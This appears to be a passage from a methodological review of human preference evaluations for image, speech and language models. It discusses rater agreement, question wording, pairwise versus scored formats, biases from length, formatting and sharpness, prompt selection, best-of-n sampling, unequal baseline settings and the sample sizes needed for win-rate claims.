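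The main risk of reporting results by group is finding differences that don't exist. With 100 independent votes from a group, the 95 per cent interval around an even split is about ±10 percentage points, so two groups with identical tastes can easily seem to disagree. A team that tests 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about one false difference. Choosing the groups before collecting votes helps, as does publishing the number of raters in each. Petrova and colleagues also used a statistical model that pulls a group's estimate towards the overall result when the group has little data, and they weighted the final ranking to match census figures. Weighting can correct the proportions of the groups in a study, but the preferences of people who never took part are still missing.

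## Question wording, rating format and interface

The same people can give different answers about the same outputs when researchers reword the question or change what appears on the screen. Otani and colleagues tested two wordings on 200 image–text pairs, with the same mix of real and generated pictures as in their recruitment test. The first used a question about general quality and the ordinary labels of a five-point scale. The second used a question about whether the picture looked AI-generated or real, and labels that described more exactly how much of the text the picture matched. With the second wording, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match to the prompt. Restricting the job to workers in English-speaking countries raised alpha by roughly as much.

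The team changed the questions and the labels together, so the test can't show which change helped. The team also narrowed the realism question. A picture can look artificial and still be good, and people probably agree more easily on whether it looks artificial than on whether it is good.

Many preference studies put several criteria into one question. Raters for *CSFlow* (2026), a paper on image generation, chose the image they preferred "in terms of its quality, realism and aesthetics". *Controlla* (Murthy, Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) uses a single preference score for whether an edited portrait keeps the person's identity, shows the right emotion and looks plausible. A method could win such a vote by doing much better on one criterion and slightly worse on the others.

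Instructions can tell annotators which criterion to put first, but that choice also influences which model wins. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) told annotators that a better-looking image should beat one that fitted the prompt only slightly better. *FOCUS* put prompt fit first and used annotators' liking only to break ties. A model that makes more attractive images but follows the prompt slightly less closely than its rival could win under the first rule and lose under the second.

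Separate questions avoid this if they measure different things. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) reports on prompt adherence, coherence and realism. But for coherence, raters were asked which image better captured the elements in the description, which is almost the same as asking about prompt adherence.

### Pairs, rankings and scales

Of the 20 text-to-image papers with human evaluation in Otani's survey, ten asked raters to choose the best output, nine asked them to rank several, and three used a numerical scale. The counts overlap because a paper could use more than one format.

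| | Choosing between two | Ranking several | Scoring one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease for the rater | Easy | Harder as the number of outputs grows | Harder, because raters need a standard of their own |
| Consistency | Usually higher | Depends on how many outputs raters must compare | Usually lower |
| Comparison over time | Only through a shared rival | Only through shared rivals | Possible in principle |
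| Dependence on the rival | Direct | Direct | Indirect |

The last two rows give the main reason Otani and colleagues scored pictures one at a time. If a score of 3.1 always meant the same thing, a team could compare its model with older models without paying to have those rated again.

Speech researchers have used such scores for decades, but a system's score can depend on which other systems are in the test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with 187 systems that listeners had scored together from 1 to 5. They then retested only the best half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of the systems. One system's score fell by 1.28 points when only the top 11 remained, five of which were recordings of real people. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, so the worst of a good group gets a low score. The retests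 used new listeners, which may explain some of the drop. Cooper and Yamagishi also point out that Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The test conditions differed, so these scores aren't directly comparable, although absolute scores are meant to be.

When listeners heard only the top 11 systems, the number of statistically significant differences among those systems rose from 2 to 25. It's better not to include bad models in a test meant to separate two good ones.

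People comparing pairs don't need to share a standard. Someone who never gives more than 4 out of 5 can still say which of two pictures is better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by comparing pairs and by scoring each painting, with five experts for each type of painting. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.795 for rankings built from pairs and 0.697 for those built from scores. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but got only one score from each expert, so the pairs supplied far more data. However, Zhao's team reports that the advantage remained when it used equal numbers of judgements. The team still needed the scores to tell whether a painting was good, because a comparison only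 shows which of two is better.

The gain in agreement from comparing outputs can be much smaller. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators assessed the same English-to-German translations in three ways. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.234 when they marked errors in one translation at a time and 0.240 when they chose the better of two. It reached 0.359 only when they marked errors in two translations side by side. Choosing the better output, the usual format of a preference study, barely improved agreement, although it cost about a third less than marking errors.

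Pairwise comparisons can also reveal differences too small to show up on a rating scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score.

The two formats may even favour different models. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores and choices for the same answers, and the two disagreed in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. Much of that is probably noise, since people who made the same kind of judgement also disagreed often. But the format also affected the comparison of two aligned models, one built with choice data and the other with score data. When people chose between answers, the first model's lead over the untrained model was 11.2 points and the second's was 5.3. When people scored the answers, the leads were 4 and 5 points. The one-point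 reversal could easily be chance, but the first model no longer had a clear advantage.

Speech researchers often use MUSHRA, a test in which listeners score several clips on the same page from 0 to 100. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) secretly included one system twice among seven clips, and it scored 68.99 and 68.47. These close scores suggest that listeners can rate seven short clips consistently, but the result may not apply to seven long answers to a legal question.

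### How presentation changes the vote

Position on the screen has only a small effect on people. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of language models, repeated a tenth of its pairs with the sides swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second answer had an advantage of 5.1 points, perhaps partly because stronger models had written more of the second answers. If position were the whole cause, a model that always came second would beat an equally good rival by about 52.5 to 47.5. Teams can cancel this effect by showing each model equally often on each side. Grids of images also need balancing. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers looking for images similar to a reference favoured those placed closer to it, though this hardly changed the results.

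Length and formatting are harder to deal with, because they are part of the output and swapping sides doesn't remove their effect. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on language models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from a French government arena. After controlling for which model wrote each answer, and for length, vocabulary and other formatting, it found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11 per cent higher odds of winning. Between equally good models, that would mean a win rate of about 52.6 per cent.

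These are correlations, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. The pattern is also not universal. Bansal and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected answers.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone experimentally in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although by the researchers' count these answers contained fewer. The researchers knew the purpose of the experiment, so their checks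 are not a perfect standard.

Those models are old, but the difficulty remains. The raters for *PARIKSHA* picked a winner in 53 per cent of the pairs in which people had marked both answers as containing invented information. That can be reasonable, since one answer may be less bad than the other, but a reader who sees only the win rate would not know that both had failed. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that direct comparison gives unimportant differences in tone and style more influence. The paper tested this on LLM judges, so it is unclear whether the same is true of people.

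Sharpness can sway raters of images, as confidence sways raters of text. *GLIDE* (2021) compared its generator with DALL-E, whose pictures were blurrier. It then repeated the comparison after passing GLIDE's pictures through the DALL-E component that caused the blur. GLIDE's win rate for realism fell from 89 to 72 per cent, so the margin δ shrank from 39 points to 22. Its win rate for matching the caption also fell, from 71 to 63 per cent. The blur may have hidden some small details, but raters probably also favoured sharp pictures on the caption question, which had little to do with sharpness.

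A developer who claims that people prefer the finished pictures need not equalise their sharpness, but one who claims better composition should equalise it or at least measure the difference. *ATune* (2026), a paper on photo retouching, breaks down its votes by how much sharper its edit was than the rival's. Screens also matter, and *CSFlow* asked participants to use a laptop or a larger display but did not otherwise control how they viewed the images.

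Showing raters a reference beside the output can change the result even more. In the standard MUSHRA test, listeners hear a human recording labelled as the reference and score the systems against it. Varadhan and colleagues found that Tamil listeners gave the human recording 85.22 and the best system 71.38. When the same recording was hidden among the clips for other listeners, the scores were 78.69 and 76.64, which reduced the gap from 13.8 points to 2.1. In a separate blind comparison, listeners slightly preferred the system to the human. The label seems to have led people to score how closely a voice matched the recording instead of how natural it sounded. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group of listeners gave the same degraded sound a much lower score when it appeared as an "anchor", a deliberately poor example included in such tests.

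Sometimes the goal is to match the reference. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) claims that its repairs of degraded images are faithful as well as attractive, so its raters saw the true image above the two repairs. Without it, they could have rewarded sharp details that the software had invented.

The evidence that time affects ratings is weaker. The fastest group in Otani's recruitment test gave generated pictures the highest realism scores, but the groups also differed in who took part. In the French votes, extra bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8 per cent after a single question but by only 3.1 per cent in longer conversations. People may care less about layout after spending longer with two models, or those who keep asking questions may have cared less about it from the start. An experiment that changed only the time allowed would settle the question.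 Some teams set a minimum time. Huang's team counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and this and other checks removed 394 of 1,685 votes.

Some forms let raters call a tie and others force a choice. *PreviewDiff* (2026) made its nine raters choose because many of them had been calling ties on style, which the method did not try to improve. But those ties showed that style had hardly changed. Forcing a choice does no harm if undecided raters guess at random, but they may follow a small cue instead. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives 293 wins, 100 ties and 64 losses, a win rate of 75.1 per cent with each tie counted as half a win. If MOSS-Image's images had always been slightly sharper, and raters forced to choose had split those 100 ties 70 to 30 in its favour, the win rate would have been 79.4 per cent.

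### Locking the overall preference first

A single overall vote doesn't show why a rater preferred one output, so many teams also ask about specific qualities. The order of the questions matters, because a rater who has just been thinking about background noise may give it too much weight in the overall vote.

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons of seven speech systems in ten Indian languages. For each comparison, the rater listened to both clips and chose one of them, "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The software locked that answer before showing six further questions about the same clips, on qualities such as intelligibility, expressiveness and noise, so raters could not change their overall vote to fit their detailed answers.

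Locking the overall vote before the detailed questions appear stops them from influencing it, but the vote can still influence the detailed answers. Someone who has just chosen clip A has a reason to rate A as clearer and livelier too. Hosking and colleagues saw something like this when they showed crowd workers an answer written for a different request. The workers called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as more factually wrong and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. Anand's team therefore goes too far in describing the detailed ratings as independent. A program could predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers 86 per cent of the time in languages it had not been trained on, but that would also happen if the overall choice had influenced the detailed answers.

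*ImageReward* (2023) had annotators rate each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the pictures by preference. This order probably makes the ranking more considered but also biases it towards those three qualities. A study of what listeners or viewers like at first impression should ask for the overall choice first.

Varadhan's team used a formula to calculate the overall score from listeners' answers. Listeners counted faults such as mispronunciations and unnatural pauses, and rated a few other qualities. The spread of the scores fell by 43 per cent in Hindi and 53 per cent in Tamil. Some of that drop follows automatically from applying the same weights to every listener's answers. The scores also partly reflect the researchers' view of what matters in a voice.

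### Winning on one criterion and losing on another

Otani's main study shows how much can depend on the criterion. These are the mean scores out of 5 for two generators on captions of everyday photographs:

| | GLIDE | LAFITE |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 2.56 | 1.77 |
| Match to the prompt | 2.96 | 3.73 |

From the same raters and captions, GLIDE's developers could have reported a clear win for realism, and LAFITE's developers a clear win for following the prompt. An overall preference vote would have depended on which quality the raters cared about more. The results also depend on the prompts. On the difficult DrawBench prompts, GLIDE still led in realism, but the two models scored almost the same for matching the prompt, with 3.41 and 3.35.

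Truthfulness is even easier to miss in an overall score. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers score answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scorers may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded much. Either way, the effect on a win rate is the same.

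A higher overall preference for a model does not show that it is more truthful. Raters can check whether a picture matches its prompt by looking at it, but checking a fact usually means leaving the page and searching. Preference can also differ from ability. In *RSI Arena*, the model with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth of ten in the human votes.

### Adjusting for length and style

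If longer, tidier answers win more votes, researchers can try to subtract that advantage. The usual method adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, and σ converts any number into a probability. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as length or the number of bold passages, and γ_f is the effect of that feature, estimated from the same votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The best-known arena for language models has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

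The adjustment can change the conclusion. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, an assistant that Nvidia's own developers had trained led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161. After the adjustment, they were level at 1,095 and 1,094. In the French arena, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But adjusting for length and response time barely changed the groups of models in *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers chose between code suggestions. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, the adjustment affected image captioning most.

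One objection to adjusting ratings for style is that style is part of what people want. Headings help readers find things, and a short answer may leave something out, in which case an adjustment that treats length as a distraction underrates the better model. One agent in *RSI Arena* received the votes on its first model and then trained a second version. The median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the adjusted rating rose from 207 points behind Nvidia's assistant to 35 behind. Either the longer answers were more useful, which seems likely since the old ones were only a few sentences long, or the adjustment had failed to remove the whole effect of length.

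Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting rankings for style brings them closer to models' ability. For 38 models, they compared the French rankings with an index that combines many capability tests. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The drop from adjusting for formatting alone was well within the range of chance. These results give no support to the idea that adjusting reveals which model is more capable. They also don't prove that style is quality, because capability tests don't measure how clearly an answer is laid out.

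The estimates can be unreliable because long answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so the effects of length, lists and bold text are hard to separate. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for bold text was 0.223 in the first round and −0.007 in the second, each estimated from roughly a thousand votes. Most preference studies in papers have fewer votes, so their adjusted results would be even less certain.

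Zilinskas's team recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Researchers comparing only two models could also put both models' answers into the same plain format and collect a second set of votes, much as the GLIDE team controlled for blur. If the win rate fell from 60 to 52 per cent, four-fifths of the lead over an even split would have come from the formatting, and readers could decide whether to count it.

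## Choosing the prompts and the outputs to be judged

A human preference study samples prompts as well as people. Its win rate compares two models on one set of prompts, and it supports a broader claim about a model only if those prompts resemble what people would ask for in some stated use, such as designing posters. As with groups of raters, the mix of prompts can determine which model wins. A model that wins 70 per cent of votes on prompts asking for lettering and 45 per cent on all others wins overall if lettering prompts make up 30 per cent of the set, but loses if they make up 10 per cent.

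### Where the prompts come from

For years, image researchers mostly used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written descriptions, as prompts. The captions are plentiful, and each comes with a real photograph for comparison. But they describe pictures that already exist, and requests to a generator are often very different. For example, one real user's prompt begins "furry caterpillar, pupa, screaming evil face, demon, fangs".

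Google teams released DrawBench and PartiPrompts with their own generators, Imagen and Parti. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* that the early test sets were small and that developers typically built them alongside their models. Later sets draw on more sources, such as DSG-1k, which Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) assembled from ten existing prompt collections for *Davidsonian Scene Graph*.

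| Prompt set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | Otani and colleagues used 1,000 | Descriptions of everyday photographs |
| DrawBench | 200 | Deliberately difficult requests, with long text, rare words and misspellings |
| PartiPrompts | About 1,600 | Requests covering many subjects and skills |
| GenEval | 553 | Short requests that test objects, counts, colours and positions |
| GenEval2 | 800 | Similar tests with more varied and complex content |
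| DSG-1k | 1,060 | Ten collections, including 200 prompts by users of image generators |
| Gecko2K | 2,000 | Half from existing collections, half written mainly with a language model |

Current human studies have no standard set of prompts. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) used four sets and asked a different question for some of them, such as which image had the right number of objects. For *T-DIG* (2026), which is about varied sets of images, the researchers paid people to use image generators until they were satisfied, and collected 405 test requests from 58 of them. Other teams, such as HunyuanImage's developers, write their own prompts.

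For *SCALE* (2026), 20 participants each judged 15 pairs, with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' requests and preferences. The description doesn't specify whether they all saw the same 15 pairs, so the 300 votes could cover anywhere from 15 to 300 prompts.

### How many prompts it takes to rank four models

Otani and colleagues recomputed four models' scores 500 times on random subsets of their 1,000 COCO captions and found that the ranking was unstable on small subsets. The paper gives two different figures for how many prompts are enough. Its description of the experiment puts the number at more than 100 for these four models, but its survey of earlier papers cites the same experiment as evidence that a stable ranking takes more than 500 prompts.

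Both figures could be right, because the number of prompts needed depends on how close the models are. If the difference between two models is half as large, a study needs about four times as many prompts to detect it. On the five-point scale, the smallest gap between any two of the four models was 0.37 points for realism and 0.18 for the match to the prompt. If 100 prompts were enough to rank the models on realism, ranking them on the match would take roughly 400, assuming that scores vary from prompt to prompt by a similar amount. Otani and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it would roughly reconcile the two figures.

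Neither number is a good general rule. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), people compared how varied the models' images were, and the researchers repeated the analysis with fewer prompts. Cutting the set to 74 concepts changed none of the results. With much smaller sets, the difference between Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 was no longer significant, although no ranking reversed. Comparing closely matched models requires far more prompts. *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026), which scores images by questions about their content instead of by preference, resampled its prompts 2,000 times. FLUX.2-dev came first in 55.2 per cent of the draws and ERNIE-Image in the other 44.8 per cent.

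Every subset in Otani's resampling test came from the same 1,000 captions of everyday photographs, so the test shows how much results vary by chance with the choice of those captions. It can't show how results would change with another kind of prompt. GLIDE, for instance, was clearly last of the four models at matching COCO captions but practically tied for second with two others on DrawBench.

### Why agreement fell on DrawBench

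Difficult prompts can reveal weaknesses that easy ones miss, but they can also be harder to judge. Otani's team measured Krippendorff's alpha on three prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match to the prompt | Real photographs among the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 0.41 | 0.48 | Yes |
| PartiPrompts | 0.21 | 0.40 | No |
| DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.19 | No |

The team suggests that DrawBench lowered agreement because its prompts are complicated and the models often fail on them. It's hard to say whether a picture that gets most of a long request wrong deserves a 1 or a 2.

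The last column, which follows from the numbers of ratings, suggests another cause. Nearly everyone gives a real photograph a high score, so including photographs makes it easier for raters to agree and raises alpha. The photographs' average scores exceeded the best generator's by more on realism (4.49 to 3.09) than on the match (4.78 to 4.35). Removing them should therefore reduce agreement on realism more, and on PartiPrompts agreement on realism did fall by about half, while agreement on the match fell only slightly. On DrawBench both fell by more than half, so the difficulty of the prompts probably did matter there. A fairer comparison would leave the photographs out of the COCO figures as well.

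### Prompts that suit the authors' model

Developers who write their own prompts tend to think of what their model does well, even if they mean to be fair. There seems to be no documented case of a team choosing prompts to make its model win a preference study, but Wiles and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They asked raters how well images from four models matched the prompts in each half of Gecko2K. When raters judged the match word by word, the average scores, from 0 to 1, were:

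| | Prompts from existing collections | Prompts written for the study |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Wiles's team works at Google, and Google's Muse came first on the prompts the team had written. SDXL, from the rival company Stability AI, came first on the existing prompts. The team was testing evaluation methods, not promoting Muse, so this isn't evidence of bias. Significance tests also showed that Muse and SDXL were about equally good on the existing prompts. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly first on one set of prompts and a distant last on the other, so the choice of prompts could have given a developer comparing its model with Stable Diffusion 1.5 either a narrow result or a huge win.

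Filtering prompts can have a similar effect. Wiles and colleagues also tried keeping only prompts on which raters mostly agreed, which left 531 of about 1,000 in one half and 725 in the other. Agreement in side-by-side comparisons rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.47 and from 0.49 to 0.54. But they warn that the remaining prompts may be easier, so a model that handles difficult requests better could lose its advantage.

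Readers could check for these problems if papers published the full list of prompts and reported who wrote them, how many the team dropped, and whether anyone had seen the models' outputs before those prompts were dropped. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) reports the most important part of this information. It describes its selection as fully automated and independent of any model's image quality.

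A prompt set can also favour a model by resembling its training data. In *PE-OPSD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to follow short requests, using prompts from the training sets of GenEval and GenEval2. Raters then compared images from one generator, Z-Image-Turbo, before and after training, on GenEval2's 800 test prompts, which were new to the model but similar in style to its training prompts. They preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time for matching the prompt and 58 per cent for appearance.

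The improvement was much smaller on other prompts. The generator's main GenEval2 score rose from 0.341 to 0.501, but its score on DPG-Bench, which has long and detailed prompts, rose only from 84.5 to 85.0. This is partly because the method teaches a model to fill in missing details, and long prompts leave less to fill in. But the researchers also found that training on GenEval prompts alone transferred poorly to GenEval2. The 66 per cent is therefore good evidence about short test prompts like those in GenEval2, but weak evidence about other kinds of prompts. Researchers can address this by stating where their training prompts came from and collecting some votes on prompts from another source, as the VVR-Easy study did.

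### One image or the best of several

Image generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If a team generates several pictures and shows raters the best one, the ratings depend on the team's selection as well as on the model.

Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, measured how much choosing among a model's outputs helps. They used an automatic score, ImageReward, to pick the best of four images for each GenEval prompt, and people judged how well the images matched the prompts.

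| Model | One image | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.431 | 0.594 |
| SDXL | 0.531 | 0.682 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.787 | 0.831 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher with the best of four images than its successor, SDXL, did with one. A study that allowed only the older model four attempts would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Choosing from four images helped the best model less, which had less room to improve on these prompts.

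On difficult prompts, picking the best of several images can even make up for a model's lack of reinforcement learning. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On the paper's hard prompts, someone who always recognised the best image would have needed to choose from about 12 base-model images to match one from a trained model.

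None of this research documents a published preference study in which the developers secretly picked their model's best images, but this would be hard to discover because the rejected images never appear. A paper can rule it out by stating how many images each model made per prompt and how the team chose among them, and by publishing the random seeds. HunyuanImage's developers gave the first two details. Developers can also be selective about which version of a model they enter in a public arena.

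Showing the best of four pictures can be fair, since many users also make several and keep one. But both models should then get four attempts, and the same person or program should choose for both.

### Rewriting the prompt for one model

Many image systems use a language model to expand a short request into a long description before the generator sees it. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do this for several generators. GenEval prompts became about 14 times as long, and the automatic GenEval scores changed as follows:

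| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| QwenImage-2512 | 0.620 | 0.839 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.850 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 0.856 | 0.859 |

Z-Image-Turbo beats QwenImage when neither model gets rewritten prompts, and narrowly when both do. If only QwenImage gets them, QwenImage wins by 0.839 to 0.737. The gain also depends on the rewriter. A smaller one raised Z-Image-Turbo's score only from 0.737 to 0.746. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) also reports uneven gains, in a test that requires reasoning. Rewriting raised the scores of weaker models by more than 20 points but helped GPT-Image and Nano Banana much less.

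These are automatic scores, and there seems to be no documented preference study in which one-sided rewriting changed the winner. But one-sided rewriting can easily happen by accident. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano-Banana-2.1 always run the prompt through a language model, while Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro makes this step optional. If a team sends the same prompt to a commercial system that does this and to its own generator alone, only the commercial system gets the language model's help. The team's own model may also be the one with the advantage. Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 to turn a request into a detailed specification before generating the image, but doesn't say in its account of the vote whether the model did so there.

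*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) argues that giving two models identical prompts is often unfair, because the wording may resemble one model's training data and not the other's. It recommends adapting the prompt to each model. That is reasonable for comparing each system at its best, but it gives developers a new way to favour their own model, which they know how to prompt. The safest design is to collect votes with the original prompts for all models, and again with rewritten prompts for all models. At a minimum, a paper should report the exact text that each generator received and whether any built-in rewriting was on. Raters should always see the original request, as they did in the study by Lin and colleagues, because they could otherwise reward details that appear only in the rewritten prompt.

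### Old rivals and unequal settings

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 shrank by two-fifths when GPT-3 got a better prompt, and image models have even more settings that can weaken a rival. The best-documented one is the guidance scale. At each step of removing noise, many generators make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then combine them:

prediction = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt)

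The guidance scale ω sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Raising it usually improves the match to the prompt and makes colours more intense, but raising it too far makes the picture look damaged. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that changing this value alone altered how often an AI judge preferred SDXL's images, in line with earlier human preference data.

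*Guidance Matters* examined eight methods that modify this process, seven of them published and one a decoy that its team had built to exploit the effect. For each method, the team calculated how far it moved the picture in the direction that ordinary guidance would, then gave the baseline an equally strong ω. On 3,200 prompts, six of the eight had beaten SDXL at its usual setting of 5.5, with win rates of 52 to 70 per cent averaged over five automatic scores. After the adjustment, four were still ahead, three of them with only 51 to 53 per cent. On one of the scores, the decoy's win rate fell from 67 to 47 per cent. The scoring programs are known to rate strongly guided pictures higher, so win rates might fall less with human raters.

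Guimarães and Perona treated a rival method, FK-Steering, fairly. It performed badly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its public default settings, so they adjusted it. In the human evaluation it then scored 0.837, just behind their own method's 0.841. With the defaults, they could probably have reported a clearer win.

Outdated baselines are easy to find. The *SCALE* study dates from October 2026, but its voters compared two ways of training Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. Using the same model on both sides is a legitimate way to isolate the effect of the training, but the benefit may not carry over to current generators. For example, the method of Guimarães and Perona beat choosing the best of four by 0.030 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by only 0.010 on version 3.5.

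To judge whether a competing model was tested fairly, readers need to know its exact version, guidance scale, number of steps and resolution, and the date of the test if the model runs on a company's servers. They also need to know how much time the team spent tuning each model. Using the competing model's default settings is defensible because most users never change them, but the comparison is unequal if the developers spent weeks finding the best settings for their own model.

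### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

A team with a budget for 600 votes could collect three on each of 200 prompts or one on each of 600. Collecting three votes per prompt measures more accurately which picture in each pair people prefer, but using 600 prompts tests the models on more requests. Differences between raters still average out with one vote per prompt, provided that enough people take part.

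Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used machine translation to test whether it is better to rate more documents or to collect more ratings per document. Three professional translators had rated each of 181 documents in translations by 13 or 15 systems, depending on the language. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. For the same total number of ratings, rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice.

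The translators' rankings help explain why. For English to Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they had both rated. Rankings based on a single document were noisy, and using more documents removed most of the noise.

Riley and colleagues caution that the best split may differ for other tasks, and the evidence supports them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that more items with fewer ratings each worked better when the measure was how many items each model won, which is close to what a preference study measures. More ratings per item worked better when the measure was average error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need more raters once the analysis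 accounts for each rater's habits. For one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. Collecting one vote per prompt is therefore a poor plan if the same three people cast all the votes.

More ratings per prompt are also useful when there are very few prompts. Otani's team collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real photographs and 13 generated pictures with the same captions. When the team randomly sampled only a few of those ratings, the generated pictures sometimes scored higher than the photographs for matching the captions, but the photographs scored higher when it used more ratings.

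For most preference studies, new prompts are a better use of money than more votes on the same prompts, especially since generating another pair of images usually costs little. But with only one vote per prompt, a team can't measure how often raters agree. It can solve this by having several people judge a random tenth of the prompts and spreading the remaining votes over as many prompts as possible.

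## How many judgements are needed, and how uncertainty is reported

The number of votes a study needs depends mainly on the size of the preference it is meant to detect. A study big enough to confirm a 70 per cent win rate may be far too small to confirm one of 55 per cent.

### The formula for comparing two models

If people have no preference between two models, each independent vote is like a coin toss, and the win rate from n votes has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50 per cent. When people have no preference, this happens by chance in about one study in 20.

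Now suppose the new model has a true margin of δ. If δ is exactly at the threshold for significance, chance will push the result below the threshold in half of all studies. To detect the difference 90 per cent of the time, a study needs δ to be another 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Lee recommends this formula for planning preference studies. The table also shows the number of votes for lower levels of statistical power.

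| True win rate | δ | Votes for 90% power | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 50% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 4,906 | 2,401 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 545 | 267 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 | 96 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 49 | 24 |

These figures leave out ties. If a fifth of the votes are ties, a team that needs 731 decisive votes has to collect about 914.

The formula also gives the smallest win rate that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With 100 independent votes, a study has 90 per cent power only if the true win rate is at least 66 per cent. With 1,000 votes, the true win rate needs to be at least 55 per cent. Detecting HunyuanImage's lead over GPT-Image, which is probably equivalent to a win rate of 52.5 per cent, would take about 4,200 votes if there were no ties.

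### How close real contests are

Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions for chatbots. The Arena figures cover 34 model pairs, each with at least 200 decisive votes.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20.0%) |
| 10th-percentile margin | 0.082 | 0.047 |
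| 25th-percentile margin | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Votes needed at the median margin | 26 | 32 |

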